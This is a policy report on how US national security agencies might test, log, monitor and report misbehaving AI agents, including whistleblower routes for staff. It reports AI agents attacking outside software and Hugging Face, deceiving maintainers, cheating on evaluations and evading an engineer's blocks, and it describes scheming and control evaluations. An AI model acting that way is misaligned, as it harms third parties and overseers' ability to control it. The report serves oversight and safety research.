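The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined separately whether models tend to distinguish tests from real use and whether they can (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). A model that can tell the difference may not mention it, so the lack of any mention in its reasoning is weak evidence that it failed to recognise the test.

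Hiding a test from an AI agent is difficult. An April 2026 entry on AISI's *Blog* describes how the institute's engineers put an open-source agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A test set in a classified network would give an agent even more clues, since real secret data is hard to imitate and testers may not be allowed to use it.

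### The September 2026 finding

On September 28, 2026, AISI reported its clearest evidence of unintended behaviour. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's newest model before its public release. They ran 100 scenarios five times each. In every scenario, the model had to solve a hard hacking exercise on a specified target. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be available by accident. Another AI model simulated the environment, so no action could reach a real system.

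The researchers wanted to know whether the model would attack outsiders whom nobody had mentioned. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2 percent of runs, Astra tried to slip harmful code into software that other people maintained. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, though it faced fewer scenarios. In some runs, Astra also deceived the software's maintainers.

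Clearer instructions prevented most of the attacks, but not all. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks in early trials, Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs (52 percent). After the researchers added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in four of 49 runs (about 8 percent).

In those same ten scenarios, Astra requested permission for a specific action in 82 percent of runs, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. Each time, Astra received an automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgment. In 44 percent of runs it treated this message as approval, sometimes after noting that no person had written it. The requests would be a useful safeguard only if they were answered by a person with time to consider them.

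These rates do not predict how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke this behavior and switched off the software OpenAI uses to block it. But some classified installations also lack software that can block a request, as Claude Gov did, so testing without it is more realistic for military use than for public use.

The researchers consider the simulation the main weakness. Astra sometimes justified an attack by saying that its target was not real, and it found some genuine errors in the simulation, so it might have behaved better on a real network. But it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and it claimed to find errors that did not exist. For example, it counted a 64-character code as 63 characters and called it fake. Suspicion of a test may have made Astra's behaviour worse, which is the opposite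 of the effect Schoen and colleagues measured. Testers therefore cannot correct for test awareness by assuming that real behaviour will be worse than the results.

AISI's experience makes the simulation objection less reassuring. In a routine hacking exercise with a live internet connection, AISI found that agents had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by Sol. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The same month, July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during another test. An agent that mistakes a real network for a simulation can do real damage, and a test can itself cause a loss of control.

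OpenAI judged the same model more favorably. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol, and OpenAI concluded that Astra was better at staying within its authorized scope. Both results can be correct, because a model can behave better on average across ordinary work but worse in unusual situations, such as a hard hacking exercise after many failures. An agency that plans to use the model for cyber operations should give more weight to how it behaves in those situations.

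### Tests for national security models

*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) contains the most detailed public plan for testing such models. Pistillo and Stix wrote it for officials at the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies who were revising their guidance on AI. The paper draws on the work of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, so they are recommending the kind of testing that Apollo does.

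They are mainly concerned with scheming, where a model pursues goals its users did not intend while hiding its aims or abilities. They want agencies to check whether a model lies, performs badly on purpose, sabotages work, cheats on its measures of success or gains access it should not have. Agencies should also check whether it disables its monitoring, tries to copy itself elsewhere or secretly passes information to outsiders. For example, a classified model might send secret data to the press.

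AISI has tested whether Claude models sabotage safety research tasks without being prompted to. In another version of the test, it gives a model the beginning of a sabotage attempt and checks whether the model continues it.

Pistillo and Stix pair these tests with control evaluations, which assume that a dangerous model has gone undetected. Human testers play that model and try to get around the monitoring, approval steps and means of shutting it down. If they succeed, the agency knows its safeguards would not contain a real one.

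Agencies would run both kinds of test during development and repeat them in operational testing. They would begin with low-stakes work and unclassified information, and report any worrying behaviour to the developmental testers. They would also set acceptable failure rates before testing began, so that nobody could change the standard to fit the results. Until new guidance was issued, the department could write these rates into its prototype contracts and refuse a production contract to any company whose model exceeded them.

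The obvious objection to such testing is that it takes too much money and staff time. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model misbehaves less than once in 1,000 uses, an agency needs about 3,000 trials without misbehavior. Testing eight kinds of behavior separately could take 24,000. The computing may be affordable. In a December 2026 test by AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000, and many tests are much shorter. Staff time is scarcer than computing. If a cleared expert spent ten minutes on each transcript, reviewing 3,000 would take 500 hours. AI can do a first reading, as it did in the Astra study, but people still have to check its judgments.

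Delay is harder to dismiss, because a model that waits six months for approval may be obsolete by then. Browne and Bailey accept that thousands of trials slow deployment, but argue that the consequences of failure in combat justify the wait. Their argument is persuasive for a weapon, but less so for a tool that formats memos. Pistillo and Stix's gradual approach helps because low-stakes uses could begin while testers continued testing the dangerous ones.

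The most serious doubt is whether the tests measure what they are meant to. Pistillo and Stix concede that they know of no test that can guarantee a model's reliability, so they compare theirs to a background check, which can turn up reasons for distrust but cannot prove good character. They also concede that researchers cannot yet set a precise threshold for scheming and that it is difficult to build a convincing trap for a suspicious model. They argue that a failure rate should be used to rule out clearly unacceptable models, not to certify good ones. An official under pressure to field a system might still treat a pass as proof that the model is reliable.

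Control evaluations are informative only if the human testers are at least as good at defeating the safeguards as the model would be, and that condition is becoming harder to meet. In AISI's December test, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the hardened network in every completed run, although nobody had planted a way in or given them instructions beyond the goal. The older Sol failed every time, so human testers who could match it might not match its successors.

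Set-up errors can also distort results. In the December test, a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network had no security staff to respond, so the result does not show that the models could defeat a defended organization. Models can also pass a test by breaking its rules. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations and reviews transcripts by hand to keep cheating from inflating the scores.

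### What secrecy does to test results

AISI learned about the router error and published it, so anyone who relies on the result can allow for it. A team in a small special access program may have nobody outside it who would ask how the router was set up. Pistillo and Stix point out that models built for classified use will probably never reach the public, so the outside researchers who probe commercial models will not examine them.

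The disagreement over Astra would also be hard to have in secret. OpenAI and AISI tested the same model in different ways and published conflicting impressions, so readers could see that the results depended on the kind of task. AISI also published five of its starting scenarios, so other researchers can judge how realistic they are. In a secret program, an official might see only the developer's favorable result and have no reason to doubt it.

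AISI based its scenarios on incidents that it and several companies had disclosed. Without those reports, its researchers might not have thought to look for attacks on outside software. Testers in separate secret compartments know of fewer past failures on which to base their tests. Even with full disclosure, testers could miss failures that no earlier model has shown. AISI calls detecting such failures an urgent and open technical question.

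Keeping programs separate also weakens the statistics. Suppose ten secret programs each run the same agent 300 times under similar conditions and see no failures. Each program alone can rule out only failure rates above about 1 percent, but together their 3,000 runs could rule out rates above about 0.1 percent. To combine their runs, the programs would need the same version of the model, the same definition of a failure and permission to share the results. A contractor now manages digital test data for the test office, and GAO has asked whether the department needs its own repository. A shared repository could meet the first two requirements, but which programs could contribute would still depend on access rules.

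Secrecy has one real advantage for testers. Published test questions can end up in the data that companies use to train their next models, and a model that has seen a test may pass without having the quality the test measures. A government can avoid this by keeping its scenarios confidential, and it can still let cleared testers from other programs use them, repeat the runs and compare results.

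## How a secret project records what its system did

Testers see only a small sample of what a system will do, so once it is in daily use, staff rely on records to find out how it has behaved. Investigators rely on them even more because they usually arrive after an incident.

### What a usable record contains

A transcript is usually enough to check a chatbot's answer. An agent also opens files, runs programs and sends messages, so investigators need a record of those actions too. For the agent that sorts maintenance records and leaves notes for itself, a useful record would have seven parts.

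| Part of the record | Example | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The weights, settings and standing instructions in use that day | Whether an update introduced the behavior |
| Inputs | The maintenance records and earlier notes that the agent read | What may have triggered the behavior |
| Actions | Each file the agent opened or changed, with the time | What it did, whatever it reported doing |
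| Permissions | The folders its account could reach, and those its task required | Whether it exceeded its authorized scope |
| Human approvals | Who approved a step, what they saw and how long they took | Whether anyone really checked |
| Anomalies | The engineer's note about three odd runs | When staff could first have known |
| Notifications | Who heard about the problem, and when | Where the warning stopped |

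A log can easily omit how long each approval took. If an officer approved 80 recommendations in four minutes, he spent an average of three seconds on each, but a log that recorded only his approvals would suggest that he had reviewed them carefully.

Investigators also need the model itself. Many models generate text partly at random, so testers may have to run the same inputs many times before a strange result reappears. They can't do that if the project has deleted the version that produced it.

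Storing all this takes little space. If the agent completes 1,000 runs a day and each produces 200 kilobytes of text, a year of logs would come to about 73 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Reading the logs is much harder. At ten minutes per run, each day's logs would take about 167 hours to read, or the full working day of 21 people.

A project could have staff read a random 5 percent of runs. If the agent leaves its notes in 1.5 percent of runs, or about 15 a day, staff would have a 54 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁵) of seeing at least one case in a day and over a 99 percent chance within a week. But if a fault occurs only once a week, they would have a 5 percent chance of seeing it that week. Automated searches can cover every run, but they work best when somebody already knows what to look for. GAO's October survey suggests that some projects may have no monitoring.

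### Keeping the record out of reach

An agent that can edit its own log can make the log useless. It might do so to hide something, or by accident while clearing disk space. The usual protection is to send each entry immediately to a separate machine, where the agent's account can add entries but cannot change or delete them.

Managers may also want records destroyed. In 1953 the CIA began MKUltra, a secret research program on controlling human behavior. Researchers gave LSD and other drugs to some people without their knowledge. In January 1973, shortly before leaving office, CIA director Richard Helms ordered his staff to destroy the program's files. He later told Senate investigators that he had wanted to spare outsiders who had helped the CIA from questions and embarrassment. Helms gave the order even though a federal records law had been in force since 1950.

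CIA staff searched for surviving papers during a Senate investigation in 1975 and found little. Two years later, an employee handling a freedom of information request found seven boxes at the agency's records center. They held mostly financial papers that a budget office had put into storage instead of returning to the program.

At a Senate hearing on August 3, 1977, a later director, Stansfield Turner, used the papers to describe 149 subprojects. These involved 185 outside researchers and 80 institutions, including 44 colleges or universities and three prisons. Six subprojects included tests on unwitting people. Another 19 probably included tests on volunteers, but Turner could not rule out that some of those subjects were also unwitting. Investigators could trace the payments, but the records seldom showed who took the drugs or what happened to them.

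Some of that information may never have been written down. The CIA's inspector general had found in 1963 that the program's managers kept few records because the work was sensitive. Protecting an archive does not preserve what managers leave out of it, so an AI project needs software that records the system's actions automatically.

The financial papers survived because a different office had its own set. An AI project could arrange this deliberately by giving a full copy of its logs to an office outside its management. But a second copy would also give spies and leakers another place to find the program's secrets.

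Cryptography can reduce the need to share the contents. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, or fingerprint, and changing one letter of the file produces a different fingerprint. The project can calculate the fingerprint of each log entry from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, eᵢ is the new entry and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint. Altering an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. A manager who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the project would have to regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside the manager's control, such as the inspector general's staff. They could later check the log against it. Holding the fingerprint would not reveal the program's secrets, because it is practically impossible to work out a detailed log from its fingerprint. The fingerprint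 would expose tampering, but it could not restore a destroyed log or prove that the project had recorded everything.

### What records law requires

The Federal Records Act applies to secret agencies as well as open ones. Agencies must document their decisions, procedures and essential transactions, and may destroy federal records only under a schedule approved by the National Archives. If someone unlawfully destroys records, the agency's head must notify the Archivist of the United States.

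On August 21, 2026, the National Archives sent agencies its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. To decide whether AI material is a federal record, officials must consider, among other things, whether the agency relied on it for a decision, used it in official business or circulated it. Using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record.

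That test works better for documents than for logs. An agency may keep an audit trail of everything its employees do with an AI system, but the National Archives does not treat the trail as a federal record for that reason alone. The trail becomes a record if, for example, the agency captures it and uses it in an investigation. Agencies do not need an approved schedule to delete material that is not a record. The act may therefore not protect a log of an agent's odd behavior until somebody notices the behavior, and reading the log might be the only way to notice it.

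The guidance discusses five common uses of AI: answering research questions, summarizing documents, transcribing meetings, drafting and revising. In all of them a person asks for text, so the list poorly fits an agent that takes a long series of actions by itself. The National Archives may issue further guidance as new uses emerge.

Even material that counts as a record may not be kept for long. An agency can destroy an "intermediary" record, which staff use to create a later record, once the later one exists. In the case of the Chinese ship, the chatbot's original answer was arguably an intermediary record, because the analyst turned it into an intelligence report. The agency could then keep the report but destroy the exchange that would explain the report's error.

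The act also does not require an agency to keep old versions of an unmodified commercial model, because commercial software is not a federal record. A model that an agency builds is a record, as is a commercial product that the agency modifies so much that the "coding is unique". It is unclear whether fine-tuning meets this standard, because it changes a model's weights but may leave its code untouched.

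The rules for development records are stricter. Approved schedules cover records of designing and testing AI systems, but no general schedule covers records used to train AI. An agency that holds training records must get its own schedule approved before destroying them.

It is reasonable to keep less, because an archive of every query would be expensive to search, intrusive for employees and attractive to spies. But each agency decides what qualifies as a record, and FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* describes the line between personal convenience and official use as a gray area. It reports that two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked President Trump for a closed-door briefing by November 11 on how the White House retains AI inputs and outputs. They argued that a separate law, the Presidential Records Act, covers his and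 his staff's exchanges with chatbots.

### Lists of AI systems

People can ask for a system's logs only if they know the system exists. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office requires most agencies to publish their AI inventories every year. It exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, and it does not cover AI inside national security systems at any agency.

The Biden administration's 2024 framework filled part of this gap by requiring national security agencies to list their high-impact uses of AI every year and report them to the president's national security adviser. That requirement has almost certainly lapsed with the rest of the framework. The Department of Defense still keeps an internal count of its use cases, but an auditor cannot learn from a count which model each project uses or who keeps its logs.

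Publishing a list of military AI projects would help an adversary decide what to attack. That is a strong reason to exempt secret work from publication, but it does not justify having no list. Cleared auditors could use a classified list to find every project that runs a model with a newly discovered fault.

### Treating a model as an insider

Standards issued in 2012 require agencies to monitor user activity on all classified networks, to catch employees who leak, steal or sabotage. This monitoring may capture much of what an AI agent does, but it was designed to track people. If an agent works through an analyst's account, its actions may appear to be the analyst's.

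*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending these programs to AI models. It defines an insider as anyone or anything that has authorized access to an organization's resources and can damage national security, intentionally or not. A model on a classified network can meet both conditions. But most existing policies describe an insider as "a person" or as "personnel", so the programs may not cover AI models.

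Under the proposal, agencies would test a model in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously to report and block harmful actions, and add controls that limit the damage if testing and monitoring fail. They would also decide in advance which behavior disqualifies a model from access, and how to contain such a model, withdraw its permissions and formally review the case. No agency has to do any of this, but the executive branch wrote many of the existing policies on insiders and could change those without Congress.

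Three of the memo's four writers work for the testing group Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more testing. They acknowledge that misbehavior in experiments designed to provoke it does not necessarily predict what a deployed model will do.

Calling the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people goes too far. Unlike a single disloyal employee, copies of one model can work in hundreds of offices and share the same flaw. The threat of prison may deter an employee but, as far as anyone knows, not a model. However, testers can put a model through the same situation thousands of times, which they could never do with an employee.

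Insider-threat offices exist to catch culprits, and they share their files with few people. If a security office opened a confidential investigation into an AI agent's strange notes, other teams using the same model might never hear of them. To prevent this, the office would have to send other projects a technical description of the notes, even if it kept the rest of the file closed.

### A central record of incidents

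The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for 2027 would give the Department of Defense an incident repository. According to the Arms Control Association, the repository would hold data on system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The ship incident would count as a near miss, because officials found the error before anyone boarded.

Near misses are useful because they usually outnumber accidents. If one in 50 dangerous incidents ended in an accident, a department that recorded only accidents would miss an average of 49 warnings before recording its first. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine systems from safety-critical industries, treats near-miss reporting as one of the main design choices. Others include whether a regulator should run the system and how to combine mandatory thresholds with voluntary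 reports. These choices matter in the military too, since a project manager may hesitate to report a near miss to the office that controls the project's budget.

The draft would also require records of the data and logic that a system uses to select targets. For a drone, the data might include the camera image, the model's confidence score and the rule that set the minimum score for a target. The logic is harder to preserve, because a neural network reaches its result through millions of calculations that do not amount to a reason. Any explanation the model writes may be wrong. Keeping the inputs and the exact model would be more reliable, because experts could then change one detail of the input at a time and see when the model's choice changed.

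Section 1634 of the same draft, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would require large AI contractors to report "any materially concerning model behavior", including deception, evasion of safeguards and unauthorized autonomous action. It would apply to companies that have or are seeking at least $100 million in AI contracts with the department, and that either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in three years or use a model from a company that has. They would have to disclose the behavior when bidding and certify every 90 days that the information was still accurate and complete.

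A contractor that learned of an acute national security risk would have 72 hours to notify the Secretary of Defense. The notice would identify the affected model, the dates, the possible effects on military missions and the steps taken so far. The Secretary would promptly send it to several offices, including the department's central AI office, US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency's AI security center. The Armed Services Committees would receive a summary within seven days.

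Contractors can only report what they know, and some, like Anthropic, cannot see how officials use their models on classified networks. Section 1634 does not require the department to tell the supplier what it observes. It also would not require the engineer who found the maintenance agent's notes to report them, because it applies to contractors.

Section 1634 makes no exception for special access programs. Its notices would go to the full Armed Services Committees, while the department's current instruction limits knowledge of waived programs to a few leaders and staff. The Secretary would write the procedures for protecting classified information and might use them to limit who saw a notice. The Arms Control Association's account of the repository mentions neither an exemption for secret programs nor a list of readers. A duty on the whole department would normally cover secret programs,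 but an entry about one would be subject to that program's access rules, so testers elsewhere might be unable to open it. The repository could partly solve this by giving all cleared testers a short description of the fault that didn't name the program.

Two other bills differ on when the duties would begin. Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require logs good enough for an investigation before the department deployed AI for uses such as lethal targeting or cyber operations outside its own networks. The bill does not count tests in a controlled environment as deployment, so a laboratory would not need those logs for them. The House's defense bill would create an incident program that also covers problems in development and testing, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. After Democrats won both chambers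 in the midterm elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the future of the defense bill uncertain.

### What the Hugging Face incident shows about detection

OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and it moved to contain them. OpenAI released the report on August 26, the same day two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports.

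OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim made it public. The dates suggest that the disclosure helped OpenAI make the connection, but do not prove it. Without a report from the victim, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection or missed it.

Investigators had plenty of evidence once they knew what to look for. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and METR could use such evidence to form a tentative view of why they had acted. Investigators could not have done this for a project that kept only its agents' final answers.

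If similar agents misbehaved inside a special access program and never left its network, there would be no outside victim to report it, so discovery would depend on the program's own staff reading the right logs. If they found nothing, they would have no reason to start an investigation.

If the agents broke into a neighboring program instead, its security staff might notice. They would probably suspect a spy first, and the monitoring data might point them to the employee whose account the agents had used. OpenAI could compare its logs with an attack that Hugging Face had described publicly. But the two secret programs' logs would be in separate compartments, and only someone with access to both could match them.

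Outside investigators would also be harder to bring in, because the program would first have to nominate them, and their findings would probably be classified.

Classified networks have some advantages over a company's network. They have fewer outside connections, and their law-enforcement style of monitoring may catch a break-in sooner. But that monitoring is much less likely to catch an AI agent that misuses files it has permission to open. Because a secret project has no outside victim to complain, it would need a cleared reviewer from outside the team to read a sample of its logs on a fixed schedule.

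## How staff can report a system they cannot control

A log of strange behavior is useful only if the person who reads it can tell someone with the power to act. Suppose the engineer who found the maintenance agent's notes is a civilian at the National Reconnaissance Office, the intelligence agency that runs American spy satellites, and her project is a special access program (SAP). When she deletes the notes, the agent writes new ones in a different folder, and when she blocks that folder, it writes to a third. She can't explain why, and she now doubts her team could stop the agent.

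### The supervisor and the security officer

An employee's supervisor is the obvious person to tell first, and he probably already has access to the program. The whistleblower laws set no deadline for his response, and he can block the report by not passing it on. Managers above him may lack access, so the employee has to check that they have it before reporting to them.

An intelligence employee who reports a problem to a superior can have legal protection. Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19), which President Barack Obama signed in October 2012, bans reprisals against intelligence employees who make certain disclosures to anyone in their direct chain of command, up to the head of the agency. It also covers disclosures to inspectors general, the Director of National Intelligence and people these officials designate, as DeVine explains in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*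 (2024), a report for Congress.

A SAP also has a program security officer, who controls access and deals with security breaches. This officer can tell the engineer who else has access to the program, and may have to investigate the agent's search for new folders as a breach. But security officers protect secrets and seldom know how an AI agent should behave. PPD-19 also doesn't list them among the people who can receive protected reports. Unless the officer is in the engineer's chain of command or has been designated to receive such reports, telling only the officer may leave the engineer unprotected.

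### The inspector general

The engineer can go to an inspector general without her supervisor's permission. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 sets out the procedure for complaints that staff intend to take to Congress. She can write to the Department of Defense's inspector general or to her own agency's, who must pass the complaint to the department's within seven days. The department's inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible and, if so, sends it to the head of the agency. The agency head has seven days to forward it, with any comments, to the two congressional intelligence committees.

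The whole process can therefore take 28 days, or 21 if she skips her own agency's inspector general. A draft in a 1998 report of the U.S. Congress would have given the inspector general 60 days for the credibility decision alone. DeVine counts the 14 days from the day the complaint arrives. In the wording on congress.wiki, an unofficial copy of federal law, the 14 days start only when the employee confirms that she intends to report to Congress, so an engineer who doesn't know this could be waiting for a decision when the 14 days haven't begun.

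If the agent leaves its notes in 15 runs a day, it will do so about 420 times in 28 days. The act does not require anyone to pause the agent in the meantime, and it sets no deadline for finding out what is wrong with it.

The inspector general's staff need access to the program before they can examine the logs, and they must also be able to understand the logs. Deeks, in Just Security, counts inspectors general among the traditional checks that her "double black box" weakens. An investigator who knows little about AI agents may struggle to judge in 14 days whether the engineer has found a danger or a glitch.

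If the log shows that the agent has opened another program's files, the engineer may still take it to the inspector general of an intelligence agency. Under the law's text on congress.wiki, her lack of clearance for those files does not make the disclosure a violation if she otherwise follows the security rules.

Senior officials can stop an investigation. The Director of National Intelligence may bar the inspector general for the intelligence community from starting or completing one if necessary to protect vital national security interests. The director must explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days. The Secretary of Defense has a similar power over the Defense Department's inspector general.

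### The congressional committees

If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or passes on an inaccurate version, the engineer may contact the intelligence committees herself. She must first send her agency's head, through the inspector general, a statement of her complaint and notice that she plans to contact the committees. She must then get and follow the head's directions for contacting them securely. The law sets no deadline for those directions, so the head could delay her by not answering. She cannot challenge the delay in court, because the act rules out judicial review.

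She has one recourse if the agency doesn't respond. She may tell any member of the two committees, or their staff, that she has filed a complaint and when. She can't describe the agent in that message, but a member who knows about the complaint can ask what happened to it.

If the program is a waived special access program (SAP), the department's instruction allows only five people on each committee to have access to the details. The agency's directions would probably send an employee with a concern to one of those people.

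### Whether an unexplained system counts

The 1998 act covers an "urgent concern", which can be a flagrant abuse, a violation of law, or a serious problem or deficiency in how an intelligence activity operates. It can also be lying to Congress about such an activity or punishing someone for reporting an urgent concern. An agent that staff cannot keep out of folders is plausibly a serious problem, so the engineer does not have to show that anyone broke the law.

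The act covers only problems that concern an intelligence activity, so it would not apply if the same agent sorted maintenance records for fighter jets. It also excludes differences of opinion about public policy, and a manager who considers the notes an acceptable risk might claim that the engineer merely disagrees with him. According to DeVine, Congress gave inspectors general "sole authority" in 2022 to decide what counts as an urgent concern. Those words do not appear in congress.wiki's copy of the section on the department's intelligence agencies, so the point may be less settled for those agencies.

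The rules against reprisal use a different list. To be protected, an intelligence employee must reasonably believe that someone has broken a law or rule, mismanaged the work, badly wasted money or abused their authority, or that there is a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. A report that "our system does things we cannot explain" fits this list badly. In a 2008 case about the chief of the US Park Police, a federal appeals court said that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may occur and what kind of harm it would be, and the engineer cannot yet say any of these things.

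The engineer would have a stronger claim if the agent had opened files without permission, which may break a security rule, or if managers had known about the notes for weeks and done nothing, which may be mismanagement. An engineer who waits until she understands the danger is therefore legally safer than one who reports it early, when staff have more time to contain it.

Staff at AI companies have faced a similar gap in protection. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, but the risks that worried them were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026).

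### Protection from reprisal

Agencies may not fire or demote staff for a protected disclosure, or take away their clearance, which would end a career in classified work. PPD-19 introduced these protections, and a 2014 law wrote them into statute. DeVine points out that the 1998 act originally contained no specific protection, although the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Making Lawful Disclosures* says the act lets employees report to Congress "without suffering reprisal".

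Enforcement of the ban on reprisal is weaker than the ban itself. If the engineer claims reprisal, an inspector general investigates, but the agency head can reject the recommended remedy. The engineer can then ask the intelligence community's inspector general for a three-member review panel, but that inspector general may decline to convene one. If the panel meets, it has 180 days to finish, and the agency head can reject its recommendation too.

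Her colleagues may have different rights, even if they work on the same agent.

| Staff member | Main protection against reprisal | Where to take a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian in an intelligence agency | PPD-19 and the 2014 law | An inspector general, then possibly the review panel |
| Civilian elsewhere in the Department of Defense | Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 | A federal employment board, then an appeals court |
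| Service member | 10 U.S.C. 1034 | An inspector general, then a military records board |
| Contractor's employee in an intelligence agency | A law of January 2018 | An inspector general, then possibly the review panel |
| Contractor's employee elsewhere in the department | 10 U.S.C. 4701 | The department's inspector general, then a federal court |

The law for service members bans reprisals but does not explain how to report a problem while protecting secrets. Under some past decisions, civilians outside the intelligence agencies whose job is to find faults must prove that managers actually retaliated, not just that the report contributed to their punishment. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, has introduced a bill to apply the easier test to them, according to his statement on Capitol Releases.

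Published evidence on reprisal cases is old but discouraging. GAO found in 2015 that the department's investigations of reprisals against service members had averaged 526 days over the previous two fiscal years, almost three times the department's 180-day limit. In 2018 The Daily Beast described an unpublished review of 190 reprisal claims at six intelligence agencies. The agencies had upheld one, after 742 days. Many of the other 189 claims may have been weak, and these numbers don't establish how many were valid. But an engineer deciding whether to speak up could reasonably expect a reprisal claim to take a long time and have little chance of succeeding.

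### Thomas Drake

Thomas Drake became a senior executive at the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2001. He told his superiors that the agency was wasting money on Trailblazer, a large program for analyzing intercepted communications, and had passed over a cheaper system with stronger privacy protections. He also spoke to congressional investigators and helped the Department of Defense's inspector general examine a complaint that former colleagues had filed in 2002. The inspector general's classified report in 2004 supported much of the criticism, and the NSA later abandoned Trailblazer.

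By then Drake had also contacted a reporter at The Baltimore Sun. He has said he gave her only unclassified information. FBI agents searched his home in 2007, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, five of them under the Espionage Act for keeping secret documents. He faced up to 35 years in prison. In June 2011, days before the trial, the government dropped all ten charges. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, exceeding his authorized use of a government computer, and received a year's probation and 240 hours of community service.

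Prosecutors did not charge Drake for complaining to the inspector general, and the rules on classified disclosures do not protect someone who gives secrets to a reporter. But reporting through the official channel did not protect him either. Drake said some of the documents in his home related to the inspector general's inquiry. John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues had revealed Drake's role to prosecutors and destroyed records that could have helped his defense. J. William Leonard, who had overseen classification across the government, said one of the documents in the case should never have been classified.

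An engineer who wants proof that an AI agent misbehaved risks prosecution if she takes the logs home, but her managers may delete them if she leaves them with the project. Giving the inspector general a copy early would reduce both risks, if the office can be trusted with it.

### The complaint of August 2019

On August 12, 2019, an intelligence employee filed a complaint about a phone call between President Donald Trump and Ukraine's president. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, judged the complaint credible and urgent within the 14 days allowed and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence.

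Maguire did not forward the complaint within his seven days. White House lawyers had told him that executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications confidential, covered much of it. The Justice Department also advised that the complaint was not an urgent concern, because the president is not a member of the intelligence community. Atkinson then told the committees that he and Maguire were in dispute, as DeVine says the law required. Members demanded the complaint and received it on September 25, 44 days after the employee filed it. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment.

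The channel worked in the sense that Congress received the complaint even though senior officials had held it back. This happened because Atkinson had a second route to the committees and members were eager to see what he had found. A complaint about an AI agent's notes would probably create less pressure. Inspectors general also risk their jobs. Trump fired Atkinson in April 2020.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

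U.S. Senator Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) to protect people who report dangers from AI. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The House version had been in committee since May 2025, but the committee had not met to amend and vote on it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

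The bill would protect staff who report a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. They would not have to show that the danger was illegal. Staff who suffered reprisal could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could ask for a jury trial if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days. Those who won their case would get their jobs back with double back pay.

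Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill of that name but want to remove its words about an appropriate response. With those words, an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the employer responded badly, and the employer could cite a token response as a defense. Gitau and colleagues also warn that the bill would leave out many of the independent researchers who test a company's models, because they don't work for that company.

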